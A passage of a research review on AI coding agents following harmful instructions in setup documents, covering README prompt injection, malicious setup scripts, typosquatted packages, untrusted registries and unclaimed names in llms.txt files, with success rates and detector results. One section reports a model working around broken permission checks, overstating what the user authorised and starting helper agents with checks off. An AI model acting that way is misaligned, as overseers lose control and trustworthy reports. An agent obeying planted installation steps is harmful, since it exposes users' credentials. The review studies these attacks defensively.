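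Kao and colleagues tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7 with access to a command line, files and the internet. They counted an attack as successful only if private data reached an outside server, which they ran. The attack failed if the agent ignored or refused the instruction, or sent a placeholder or a harmless file. For each experiment, they averaged the results of three random samples of 200 files from the 500.

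This definition of success is strict, which makes a rate as high as 85% more striking. Results were similar across the programming languages. The 85% is the paper's headline figure, not an average, and some conditions gave higher rates. The rate varied with how the researchers wrote and placed the instruction, and after an early comparison they used the most successful phrasing in the later experiments. Some of the finer comparisons used only seven trials each.

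The bigger limitation is the age of the model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic has released several generations since, most recently the one in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The experiment is good evidence that a capable agent could treat a harmful step as an ordinary part of an installation, but poor evidence of how often a current agent would.

### Other models and other agents

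Kao and colleagues also ran a simulation with four models from three companies: Gemini Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-oss-20b and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model had a set of ready-made functions, some of which would leak private data in a real system. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of the leaking functions. Across 150 trials per model, the success rate ranged from 46% to 79%, depending on the model.

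These rates can't be compared with the 85% from the main experiment, where the agent had to find the right file, write a working command and get the data through a real network. In the simulation, it only had to choose a function. An agent could try to follow every planted instruction and still score 0% in the main experiment if it failed to carry them out. The models and tools also differed, so the lower simulated rates don't mean that these models were more careful than Claude Sonnet 3.7. The simulation does show that the problem wasn't confined to one company's models.

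The researchers then tested three other agents, OpenDevin, OpenManus and Browser Use. All three tried to carry out the planted instructions, but none got the data out. OpenDevin came closest. It found the right file and wrote and ran the correct command, and the transfer failed only because its container (a common kind of sandbox) blocked outbound traffic.

Kao and colleagues call this "a capability gap, not a security gap". That describes the model fairly, since the README had fooled it completely. But the container did give the user security, because it kept the file private without anyone having to recognise the attack. It would have worked equally well against an instruction that was new to every filter.

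Most installations need to download something, so a container with no network access would also stop many legitimate ones. The user would have to allow particular sites. The block also prevents only one kind of harm, and wouldn't stop a step that edits a settings file on the same machine. Kao and colleagues measured only data theft, though they name lasting compromise of a computer as a further danger.

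### People and filters as reviewers

Human review may not catch a harmful step before the agent runs it. Kao and colleagues asked 15 people to review three READMEs each, and nobody identified the planted instruction in any of the 45 reviews. The reviewers were aged 23 to 30, came from one European university, mostly had technical backgrounds, and had all used READMEs before. In about half of the reviews, they reported nothing odd, and in 40% they mentioned only grammar or awkward phrasing. In 6.6%, they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate but didn't point to the instruction.

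However, the researchers had asked the 15 readers to comment on clarity and completeness, not security, because a warning about attacks would have made them unusually suspicious. The result therefore applies to someone who skims a README before using it. It is little evidence of how a security engineer looking for attacks would do, which the researchers list as a test still to be done. Someone who gives an agent a link without opening it provides even less protection than these readers did.

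The researchers tested two kinds of automatic filters, 12 rule-based scanners from a toolkit called LLM Guard and six language models that answered a short question about whether a README was safe. Eight of the scanners detected none of the attacks. The table gives the results for the other four scanners and the language models on READMEs that contained the harmful instruction directly.

| Detector | Honest READMEs flagged | Altered READMEs flagged |
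| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanner for personal data | 90% | 100% |
| Scanner for program code | 90% | 90% |
| Scanner for listed words | 70% | 100% |
| Scanner for prompt injection | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% |
| o3 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% |

Setup documents need commands to be useful, so a scanner that flags code will raise false alarms on nearly all the benign ones. The word scanner's list included "test" and "hello", which are common in benign READMEs. The injection scanner flagged benign and altered files equally often, so its warnings didn't help tell them apart. A user who installed these scanners would soon learn to ignore their warnings.

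GPT-4o and o3 did much better, catching nine in ten of these altered files without a false alarm. This is more encouraging than the paper's conclusion that neither kind of detector is reliable, but that conclusion also covers a second set of altered documents, on which the models did worse. All the rates are in whole tenths, so there were probably about ten files of each kind. With so few files, the lack of false alarms is weak evidence, because a detector that wrongly flagged one in ten unaltered READMEs would still clear ten in a row about a third of the time. However, the one-line question was deliberately basic, and Kao and colleagues expect better prompts to catch more.

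In this study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed most of the planted instructions under the worst conditions when acting as an agent, and caught only three in ten when acting as a reviewer. SlowMist's procedure for OpenClaw has the user ask the agent to look for risks in the guide before deploying it, but a user of this model would have gained little from that check.

### When the README looks normal and the script is harmful

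*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) has a test set of 300 tasks on a virtual Linux desktop, and the user's request is innocent in every one. In 13 of them, the user asks the agent to set up or run a software project. The project's README looks like an ordinary guide, but one of its steps is to run a script that does something harmful. A filter that reads only the README would have found nothing, because the harm is in the script. One script appears to install the project's requirements but also sends the project's files to a remote server.

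Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 10 of the 13 tasks (76.9%) and Claude 4.5 Opus in 9 (69.2%). Six open-source models ranged from 61.5% to 84.6%. The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a successful attack if any run ended in harm, so these rates are higher than the chance of harm in a single run. If a task had a 50% chance of ending in harm on each run, it would count as a successful attack 87.5% of the time. With only 13 tasks, the difference between Sonnet and Opus is a single task.

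The run records show that neither Claude model opened the setup script before running it in any of these tasks. Both read the README carefully, often in full, and trusted its description of the script. But in another task, where the script arrived by email, Opus opened the file first, recognised that it would steal passwords and keys, and refused to run it. So the weakness was in deciding when to check a script, and a harness could remove that decision by scanning every script before it runs.

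Ding and colleagues also found that in the 250 tasks without fake pop-up windows, the Claude models nearly always either refused at the first step or didn't refuse at all. This pattern is a problem in setup work, where the first step is usually harmless and the dangerous one comes later, while the model is trying to get the program to run.

Adding a written instruction to identify and refuse harmful actions helped only partly. The researchers tested it on 50 tasks, of all kinds, on which Opus had caused harm in every run. Opus's harm rate fell from 100% to 50%, and Sonnet's fell from 98% to 84%.

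The overall rate worsened from 73.0% to 92.7% when GPT-5 planned the tasks and gave them to Sonnet in pieces, apparently because one small step doesn't reveal the purpose of the whole job. On the 13 README tasks, the count rose only from 10 to 11, perhaps because Sonnet was already failing most of them.

### A live test with OpenClaw

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) found much lower rates for one kind of setup document. The researchers ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for email and chat and a wallet holding a small amount of cryptocurrency. In one part of the study, the user asked OpenClaw to follow the setup steps in an online programming tutorial. The tutorial contained a planted instruction with one of five goals, such as forwarding private email or transferring money. The researchers presented each goal in ten ways, for a total of 50 cases per model.

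Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the attacker's goal in 10 of the 50 cases (20%). GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 didn't complete it in any.

One of the five goals was to turn off the server's firewall and automatic security updates. Among these studies, this is the closest to a test of a document that weakens containment. Zhao and colleagues checked the server's actual settings instead of relying on the agent's account. Four models scored 0% overall, so none of them turned off the protections because of the tutorial. However, none of the five goals involved loosening the agent's own permissions, which are separate from the server's firewall.

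Newer models probably explain part of the gap between 0% here and 85% in the README study, but the planted instructions also differed in how plausible they were. Kao and colleagues checked that each planted step looked plausible in its README, whereas a request to transfer cryptocurrency has no obvious place in a programming tutorial. A model could reject that request as irrelevant to the task even if it couldn't tell a safe installation step from a harmful one.

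The type of document also mattered. Zhao and colleagues put the same goals, in the same ten forms, into a to-do list on the server and asked OpenClaw to complete the items. Claude Opus 4.6 again carried out the attack in 0% of cases, but Kimi K2.5 did so in 12%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30%, GPT-5.3-Codex in 34% and GLM-5 in 50%. GLM-5 had resisted all 50 versions of the tutorial, so a good result on one type of document is not enough to call a model safe with setup documents in general.

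Agents did even worse in the tests with software projects. In these tests, the harmful instructions were in a package's code rather than in any text, and they ran when the agent installed or used the package. Four models failed all four cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 failed two. The researchers acknowledge that four cases are too few to give a meaningful failure rate, but the results are consistent with the script tasks of Ding and colleagues, in which the agents also ran code they had not inspected.

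The study also shows how much the harness's labels matter. OpenClaw gave the model the tutorial as tool output but group-chat messages in the user's role, even when a stranger had written them. All five models obeyed the stranger in all 15 group-chat cases. As Xu and Wu explain, an instruction file also reaches a model as an instruction, so a low rate of obedience to fetched tutorials may not hold when the same sentence is in a file like AGENTS.md.

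Zhao and colleagues then added a defence with two parts. A filter checked for suspicious text before the model read it, and a set of fixed rules determined whether each tool call was allowed, needed a person's approval or was blocked. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack succeeded. The researchers had written some of the rules with these particular attacks in mind, so that result doesn't carry over to other attacks. On ordinary tasks, the rules interrupted only 9 of 899 tool calls, which suggests that limits outside the model needn't disrupt normal work much.

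The measurements have some weaknesses. A GPT-5.3 model judged whether the attacks had succeeded, and one of the tested models came from the same family, although the researchers also checked emails, transactions and settings directly. They didn't repeat runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

### What newer models' injection tests cover

AI developers publish a system card with each major model to describe how they tested it. The cards from 2026 report large improvements in resistance to prompt injection. In June, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Claude Opus 5 then beat that result, and Anthropic wrote that, within agent safety, Opus 5 had improved most at resisting injection in coding, computer use and browser use.

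The figures below come from developers' own tests and the Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report the figures for browser use. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, quotes the coding figures from Anthropic's system card, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's results from August.

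| Model | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, without added safeguards | 31.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser use, with safeguards | 0.5% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
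| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, after 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 2.94–3.77% | TechRepublic |

Rows with different tests can't be ranked against each other. Some rates are for a single attempt and others cover several. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time. In the first two rows, much of the protection came from safeguards added to the model, which someone running the same model in a different harness may not have.

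Even a low rate can matter when many agents read the same setup document. If 3% of agents followed a planted instruction, a guide that 1,000 agents used would compromise about 30. But TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the likelihood of a breach in real use.

It is harder to tell whether the test cases include setup documents. TechRepublic lists code repositories as one route for the kind of attack OpenAI tested, along with emails, webpages, uploaded files and tool responses. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public injection competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and government institutes, also name documents and code repositories as sources of risk. An Anthropic system card divides its injection tests into coding, computer use and browser use, without a separate category for setup documents. The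 coding tests may well include a README, but an overall coding rate doesn't show how the model handled it. Coverage also varies between cards. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 reported tests of only one route, connectors to outside services, using attacks OpenAI already knew.

No developer or outside group appears to have published a separate figure for how often models from late 2026 follow harmful instructions in setup documents. Testing has continued for prompt injection in general. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, and the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes a further improvement. The November card for Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't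 establish reliability in other settings. Similarly, good results on general injection tests don't establish that agents will reliably resist harmful instructions in setup documents.

The low rates may not carry over to setup guides. In a typical injection test, the planted instruction competes with the user's request, and a model can do well by sticking to that request. With a setup guide, following the document is the task. Newer models still do this readily when nothing looks malicious. In the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of the models that almost always ran the outdated test command. That command was harmless, so the result doesn't predict how the same agents would treat a dangerous one. It does mean that a model can resist injection well and still carry out a bad instruction from an honest author.

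Injection tests also miss cases where an agent loosens its own limits without outside prompting. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks to finish a task, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In less than 0.01% of cases, the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off.

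## Do agents notice a wrong package name or an untrusted source?

A setup document can do harm by naming the wrong package or sending the reader to an untrusted source for the right one, even if none of its instructions look suspicious. Both tricks worked on people long before agents could install software.

For his bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg, Nikolai Tschacher uploaded about 200 harmless packages, with names close to those of popular ones, to the public registries for Python, JavaScript and Ruby. Each contained a small program that reported back to his server and displayed a message about the user's probable mistake (Edge, 2016, *Typosquatting in package repositories*). According to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*, the packages ran 45,334 times on 17,289 computers between early November 2015 and late January 2016, and about half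 of the confirmed installations had administrator rights. The message linked to a page about the experiment, but hardly anyone visited it.

The larger number counts messages to the server, although *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites it as installations in two weeks. Edge puts the collection period at roughly two months. Nuclear Monster's *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016) quotes Tschacher's explanation that the total is inflated mainly because Python's installer ran each setup file twice. The count of 17,289 computers is therefore the better measure. The experiment doesn't give an error rate, because nobody counted how many people typed the correct names in the same period.

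### Three properties of a safe installation

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether agents notice a wrong name or source in a project's setup material. They define a safe installation by three properties:

- authentic: the package comes from a trusted registry and not from an attacker's server;
- intended: the name belongs to the package that the project actually needs;
- safe: the version has no known, unpatched flaw.

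A package's name, source or version can be wrong even when the other two are right. For example, a correctly named package from the official registry can be an old version with a published flaw. A copy with the right name and a recent version number can still contain anything if it comes from a stranger's server.

Bagmar and Saraf built twelve scenarios, each a plausible Python project with working code and one problem in its setup material. They tested nine pairings of harness and model. Claude Code ran Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and GitHub's Copilot CLI ran the same Opus and Sonnet models. Codex ran three GPT-5 models. The ninth pairing was Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, set to pick its model automatically.

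The researchers asked the agent to read the project files, install everything the project needed and check the result by importing the main module, without mentioning security. They ran each pairing ten times in most scenarios. In four of the name scenarios and the one about known flaws, they ran each pairing on ten different packages, three times each. They did more than 2,000 runs in total, all in June 2026.

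The researchers counted a problem as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything. A warning after installation counted as a failure. They scored runs mainly from the commands the agent had issued and the packages on the machine afterwards, so an agent couldn't earn credit by describing checks it hadn't made.

### Names, sources and versions

The totals below add up the results for all nine pairings.

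| Problem in the setup material | Property at risk | Caught before installation | Lowest and highest pairing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misspelled name in the project's dependency list | Intended | 270 of 270 | 30 of 30 in every pairing |
| Plausible alternative spelling of a name | Intended | 217 of 270 | 2 of 30 and 30 of 30 |
| Untrusted registry, two variants | Authentic | 47 of 180 | 0 of 20 and 20 of 20 |
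| Version with a known flaw | Safe | 0 of 270 | 0 of 30 in every pairing |
| Package suggested by an error message | Intended | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 in every pairing |

Agents are good at noticing misspelled package names. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the perfect score for dependency lists to agents having to read the names to install from the list. That may hold only for short lists. In another scenario, with 377 altered names in one file, agents caught the problem in 44 of 90 runs. Three pairings caught it every time and three never did.

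A plausible alternative spelling, such as a two-word name without its hyphen, is harder to notice because a real package could easily have that name. Cursor tried to install the wrong package in 28 of 30 runs, more than half of the 53 failures in this scenario. The other eight pairings caught 215 of 240. The failures involved all ten packages, so one especially confusing name doesn't explain them. In Claude Code, the small Haiku model caught 23 of 30 and the larger Sonnet caught 19, though a gap of four runs could easily be chance.

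These results look surprisingly good compared with those in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026), where language models that examined packages failed to identify typosquatting 74.9% of the time. The paper explains that recognising an imitation requires outside data on which packages are popular. Bagmar and Saraf's agents had more information, because each project in the name tests included a small program that imported the package, and an agent could compare that program with the setup instructions. Most of the genuine names were also well known. An agent that recognises a misspelling of a famous package may do worse with an obscure package in a project that gives no other clue.

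Most pairings missed untrusted registries, which were on the agent's own computer in one variant and at an outside web address in the other. Two further scenarios put the redirection in less visible parts of the project, one of them in the package manager's own configuration. Agents caught the redirection in 55 of 180 runs of these two scenarios.

An extra registry is a weak warning sign on its own, because legitimate projects often use one. Bagmar and Saraf found that the registry for a version of the machine-learning library PyTorch appears in over 10,000 dependency files on GitHub. They suspect, but didn't test, that models learn about misspelled packages from security advisories in their training data, which rarely mentions malicious registries.

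One exception was Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which caught both variants in all 20 runs. Before refusing the local registry, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that searched for passwords and keys. This shows that the model can recognise a harmful package, but it is weaker evidence that the model treats an unknown registry as a reason to stop.

In most of the results, agents did not notice problems with a source, but many avoided one kind. In this scenario, a company's private registry supplied a package the project needed, along with a tampered copy of a common public tool. The five pairings with Claude Code or Copilot CLI avoided the tampered copy in all 50 runs, while the four with Codex or Cursor avoided it in only 5 of 40.

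The researchers specified old versions of ten widely used packages, with flaws that had been public for years. No agent refused these versions, though the models could describe the flaws when asked directly. In a separate experiment on one such package, Sonnet 4.6 refused in 2 of 10 runs without security instructions and in all 10 when told to check versions. The models knew about the flaws but rarely acted on that knowledge when given an ordinary setup request.

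This is a less serious failure than installing a stranger's code. The project asked for that exact version, and someone reproducing an old result may need it. Installing it with a clear warning could be what the user wants. Under the study's rules, though, only a warning before installation would count.

### The error message that every agent refused

In one scenario, the project's code contained an error message recommending an extra package. Every pairing declined to install it in every run. The agents noticed that neither the README nor the dependency list mentioned the package, and that the project already contained the component that was supposedly missing.

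Bagmar and Saraf conclude that agents distrust installation advice in a program's output but are less wary of similar advice in a project's own files. The labels a harness puts on text can't fully explain the difference, because an agent that opens a README with a tool also receives it as tool output. The model has apparently learned that a README is a normal place for installation steps and that an error message is a less reliable one. That assumption is often sensible, but it fails when someone has altered the README.

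The perfect score may somewhat overstate the agents' caution. With the Codex models, the project's own component often loaded, so the error message did not appear. Those runs ended safely but did not test whether the model would have resisted the advice.

### One model in two harnesses

The study's main claim is that the result depends on the pairing of model and harness. Two models ran in both Claude Code and Copilot CLI, on identical projects. For the two untrusted registries, they caught the problem this often:

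| Model and registry | Claude Code | Copilot CLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8, registry on the same computer | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8, registry at an outside address | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry on the same computer | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry at an outside address | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The first and last rows stand out because Opus did far better in Claude Code and Sonnet did far better in Copilot CLI. If the harness made no difference, gaps this large would arise by chance in about one in 9,000 experiments for Opus and one in 90,000 for Sonnet. The researchers had 26 such comparisons to choose from (two models on thirteen tests), which makes a chance result more likely, but not nearly enough to explain these two gaps.

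Results can vary a lot between runs even when the setup stays the same. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models through three harnesses on programming tasks. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. They recommend reporting any difference between harnesses alongside the results of a rerun. Bagmar and Saraf reran their most important condition, Opus in Copilot CLI. It caught the local registry in 1 of 10 runs the first time and 9 of 30 the second, so it missed the registry in most runs both times.

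Liu and Han also found a few real harness effects, whose direction depended on the model. OpenCode, an open-source harness, scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model, but 14 points above one of them with a different model. So a reversal like the one between Opus and Sonnet isn't unusual. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, concludes that evaluations should treat the model and harness together as the thing tested. A claim such as "Opus 4.8 detects untrusted registries" therefore needs to name the harness too.

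Swapping the harnesses doesn't show that either one is safer. Opus did at least as well in Claude Code as in Copilot CLI in every scenario, but Sonnet's results were mixed. On the two hardest kinds of package name, Sonnet caught 37 of 60 in Claude Code and 55 of 60 in Copilot CLI. This is apparently because it tended to run the README's installation line as written in Claude Code, but to write its own dependency list first in Copilot CLI. When the project redirected the package manager's configuration, however, Sonnet caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and in none in Copilot CLI.

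The swap also doesn't show which part of a harness matters, because it changed the standing instructions, tools and default settings together. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Copilot CLI's results with the outside registry to security advice in its standing instructions. The table is consistent with this, since both models caught that registry every time, but nobody tested Copilot CLI without the advice.

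Their explanation for Claude Code is less convincing. They attribute Opus's success to a pause before each command, when Claude Code normally waits for the user to approve it, but they ran every test without a user present. Sonnet ran in the same harness and still missed the outside registry every time. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) compared harnesses with and without an approval step, using a script that approved everything. Agents looked for evidence of a package's origin in 3 of 960 trials with the step and 6 of 960 without it. Those rates are too low to rule out a small benefit, but they don't support the idea that a pause alone makes an agent more careful. Shan didn't test what happens when a person can refuse.

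The local registry was also a questionable test of trust. Developers often run a registry on their own computer, and Bagmar and Saraf left this scenario out of a later experiment because an agent could reasonably consider it harmless. Opus in Copilot CLI may have assumed this, since it refused the outside registry every time. The failure would still have harmed the user, because the package was malicious in both cases.

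### When a warning comes too late

Agents often noticed a wrong name after trying to install it. In the tests with 40 package names, agents eventually corrected or reported the mistake in 68 of the 91 failures. A user who read only the final message might think the agent had been careful.

Whether that warning helps depends on when the package's code runs. Python's installer can run a package's code during installation, as Edge explains, so a malicious package may have copied a password before the installer finishes. *Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes code that runs later, either when a program imports the package or only when the program calls a particular function. The setup request in Bagmar and Saraf's study also included importing the project's main module as a check, so code that runs on import could run before the agent wrote its report.

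Removing the package doesn't undo any of this. The user would have to replace every password and key the package could have read, and might not know which ones those were. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes two packages on Python's main public registry that stole credentials every time Python started, so unrelated work on the same machine could have triggered the theft.

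A warning that comes after installation can sometimes still prevent harm. Jandali and colleagues examined two real malicious releases that did nothing suspicious when a test program imported them. The suspicious behavior appeared only when the program called the functions an application would use. A user who removed such a package right after installing it could avoid harm. But this also means that an installation with no suspicious behavior is poor evidence that a package is harmless.

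Old versions with known flaws also leave some time to react, because a flaw does no harm until someone exploits it. After installing the old version, Opus 4.8 named the flaw in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. The other seven pairings of model and tool never mentioned it. The warnings are useful, even though Bagmar and Saraf count them as failures, because a developer who reads one can upgrade before releasing the program.

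The warnings depend on the model's prior knowledge. In a second experiment, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each installed 20 flawed package versions in each of three languages: Python, JavaScript and Rust. Neither model mentioned any flaw in the Python or Rust packages. The JavaScript installer prints a security notice after installation, which Opus passed on all 20 times and GPT-5.5 only once. Opus's silence about the Python packages is odd after its 28 warnings in the first experiment. A likely reason is that the flaws in the first experiment dated from 2020 to 2024, while those in the second came from advisories collected in 2026, which may not have been in the model's training data.

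The 68 late corrections may also overstate how well agents notice wrong names. Nobody had registered those names, so the installer would have reported that no such package existed, and that error could have alerted the agent. The researchers saw this in their Rust test, where Sonnet and GPT-5.5 corrected a misspelling only because the build failed. If an attacker had registered the name, the package would have installed without that error.

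Agents can find a malicious package when asked to look, but they may install it without checking first. Sonnet 4.6 installed one from the local registry in all ten runs. When the researchers then asked for a quick security review, it identified the package and recommended removing it every time.

### Small samples and no human comparison

Ten runs are enough to show a large difference but not to measure a rate precisely. Under the statistical method Bagmar and Saraf use, a score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, and a score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. So a perfect score in the tables doesn't mean a pairing would catch the problem on every machine.

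Apart from the tests with ten packages, each scenario also had only one example. Ten runs on the same project show how consistently an agent handles that project, but not how it would handle a different registry address or a differently organised project. The basic weakness isn't limited to Python, though the tests in JavaScript and Rust were also few. In those tests, only one of the three models, Opus 4.8, refused an untrusted registry before installing, and it did so only when the registry was at an outside address.

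The researchers checked for false alarms on a few projects that had nothing wrong with them. Every agent installed the correct packages and gave no unnecessary warnings, so the agents were not suspicious of everything. But there were too few of these projects to show how often a cautious agent would interrupt ordinary work.

The study also had no human control group, so it doesn't show that agents are worse than people. A developer in a hurry might well miss an unfamiliar registry, and none of the 15 reviewers in the README study by Kao and colleagues identified a planted instruction. The nearest comparison Bagmar and Saraf offer is a study by other researchers of 117,062 changes to software dependencies, in which agents chose versions with known flaws in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%. This gap is hard to interpret because agents and people may have been working on different kinds of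 project.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the twelve scenarios on the models that replaced these. The harnesses have also changed. Bagmar and Saraf used Claude Code 2.1.170 in June, and by October other researchers were using 2.1.287. The exact rates therefore apply only to the versions tested, and newer versions could do better or worse on any of them.

In the closest follow-up, from September 2026, Shan tested whether agents look for evidence of where software came from. Shan copied six real research projects and added material such as digital signatures and signed records of how the software had been built. Some of the signatures came from the wrong party, as they might after a hijacking. Shan then asked three models to install the projects, for a total of 1,920 trials, with the method and analysis fixed in advance.

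Agents opened any of this material before installing in only 9 trials, all with Claude Sonnet 5. They never ran a command to check a signature, so they could not find out that some signatures were wrong. In a smaller test of more capable models, Claude Fable 5 opened none of it in 50 trials, and GPT-5.6 opened none of it in 72. Comments made after installation didn't count, for the same reason as in Bagmar and Saraf's study.

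Shan's study shows that greater capability didn't lead these models to check a package's origin unprompted. That doesn't mean they would accept a misspelled name or a strange registry. The projects were already on the machine under their real names, so the agents had less cause for suspicion. The test machines also had no network access, and about two thirds of the installation commands failed, mostly because other packages were unavailable.

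There is evidence about package versions from a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave it programming tasks in Claude Code and let it choose its own packages. It chose a release other than the latest in 42 of 146 runs (29%), with no attacker or misleading document involved. An older release isn't necessarily flawed, and in a few runs the model deliberately chose one to suit other software on the machine.

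How often the version number was out of date depended almost entirely on how the agent obtained it. For Python packages, the agent mostly used a tool that looks up the latest release, and the version was out of date in 0 of 21 runs. GitHub's automation service has no such tool. There, Opus 5.5 wrote the version from memory, and the version was out of date in all 30 runs.

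## Can honest documentation lead an agent to install unsafe code?

An agent can install a stranger's code by following a company's documentation exactly as the company wrote it. This can happen when the documentation names a package or web domain that nobody owns, and a stranger then registers it.

### The llms.txt study

In August 2026, Alon Hertz and other researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported how often large companies' websites have this weakness. They examined llms.txt files and the longer llms-full.txt files that many sites also publish. On a software company's site, these files often include installation steps.

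In *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, Schneier (2026) reports that researchers scanned 6,214 live domains belonging to defence contractors, big technology companies and Fortune 500 members, and found 8,265 files. On 120 sites, a file pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered.

That is about 2% of the domains. The rate among sites that had a file could be a little higher, but it was at most 2.9% if no site had more than two files.

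The researchers then registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages under them. Each package contacted the researchers' server when a computer ran it. Within an hour, the server received a connection from a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups.

The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives slightly different figures of 8,565 files, 237 bad references and a first call after four minutes. One of the two file totals probably has a mistyped digit. The other figures are compatible, because a site can have several bad references and four minutes is within an hour.

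Tom's Hardware reports that, in one case, the researchers found real malware already published under a name from a vendor's documentation. So the danger isn't only theoretical, but one case doesn't show how often attackers look for such names.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* attributes the faulty references to human error, copying mistakes, renamed or abandoned packages, and text that a language model made up. A company might write its documentation before a release, rename the package at the last minute and forget to update one page. Its staff may never notice, because they already have the software installed.

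### What the recorded processes prove

The test packages also recorded the installer's chain of parent processes (the program that started it, the program that started that one, and so on). According to Schneier, these chains showed that coding agents were involved, including Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

This record matters because a call from a new package is weak evidence by itself. Automated systems download almost everything that appears on a public registry. Aikido has registered many unclaimed names to keep them from attackers. It reports that such a package normally gets 60–100 downloads on its first day, from security scanners and servers that copy the registry, and none afterwards.

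Some scanners also run what they download. StepSecurity describes an incident from a July 2026 Anthropic report, in which a security company's scanner installed a Python package to check it for malware. Hidden code in the package ran and sent out the company's credentials. A quick call from a large company's network could therefore come from a scanner, but this is much less likely if the process chain includes a coding agent.

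The chain is good evidence that an agent started the installation, but it doesn't show where the agent found the name or whether a person approved the installation. The agent may have read the name in llms.txt, but the vendor's ordinary documentation could contain the same mistake, or the user could have pasted the command. The name of a harness doesn't identify the model, since some harnesses can run several.

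The results also can't be used to rank the agents. A ranking would require a count for each agent, as well as the number of times each one read a faulty instruction and declined to follow it. A popular agent could appear in more chains than the others even if it was the most careful.

Still, the study found that some agents in real companies had permission to install a package that had only just appeared and did install it, which laboratory tests can't show.

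### How common the files are and what they contain

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed llms.txt in September 2024 as a short, curated map of a website. In July 2026, Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, requested the file from millions of sites, most of them chosen at random from those it could reach. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports that 11.72% of the requests returned a text file.

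Adoption is often higher among technology companies. In June, webhosting.today (2026) found the file at 110 of 736 hosting and infrastructure companies, or 15%. In September, ai.rud.is (2026) found it at 34 of 100 cybersecurity companies. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) found that 28% of 26,886 sites that offer programming interfaces had one in November. About a third as many had a security.txt file, which tells people where to report a security flaw.

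Most of the 584,107 llms.txt files that Common Crawl analysed, counting both short and long versions, probably have nothing to do with installing software. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* traces only 0.47% to platforms made for software documentation, though some of the 34% with no identifiable generator may also belong to software companies. Software generated at least 68% of the files from templates, and the website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%.

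Some publishers evidently didn't read their own files. About 1.4% of the files contained leftover text from a chatbot's answer, most often a placeholder for the company's name. Another 2.5% came from domains that were for sale. One domain seller's template passed all of Common Crawl's structural tests, although it contained only a sales pitch and no links. Correct formatting therefore doesn't show that anyone maintains a file.

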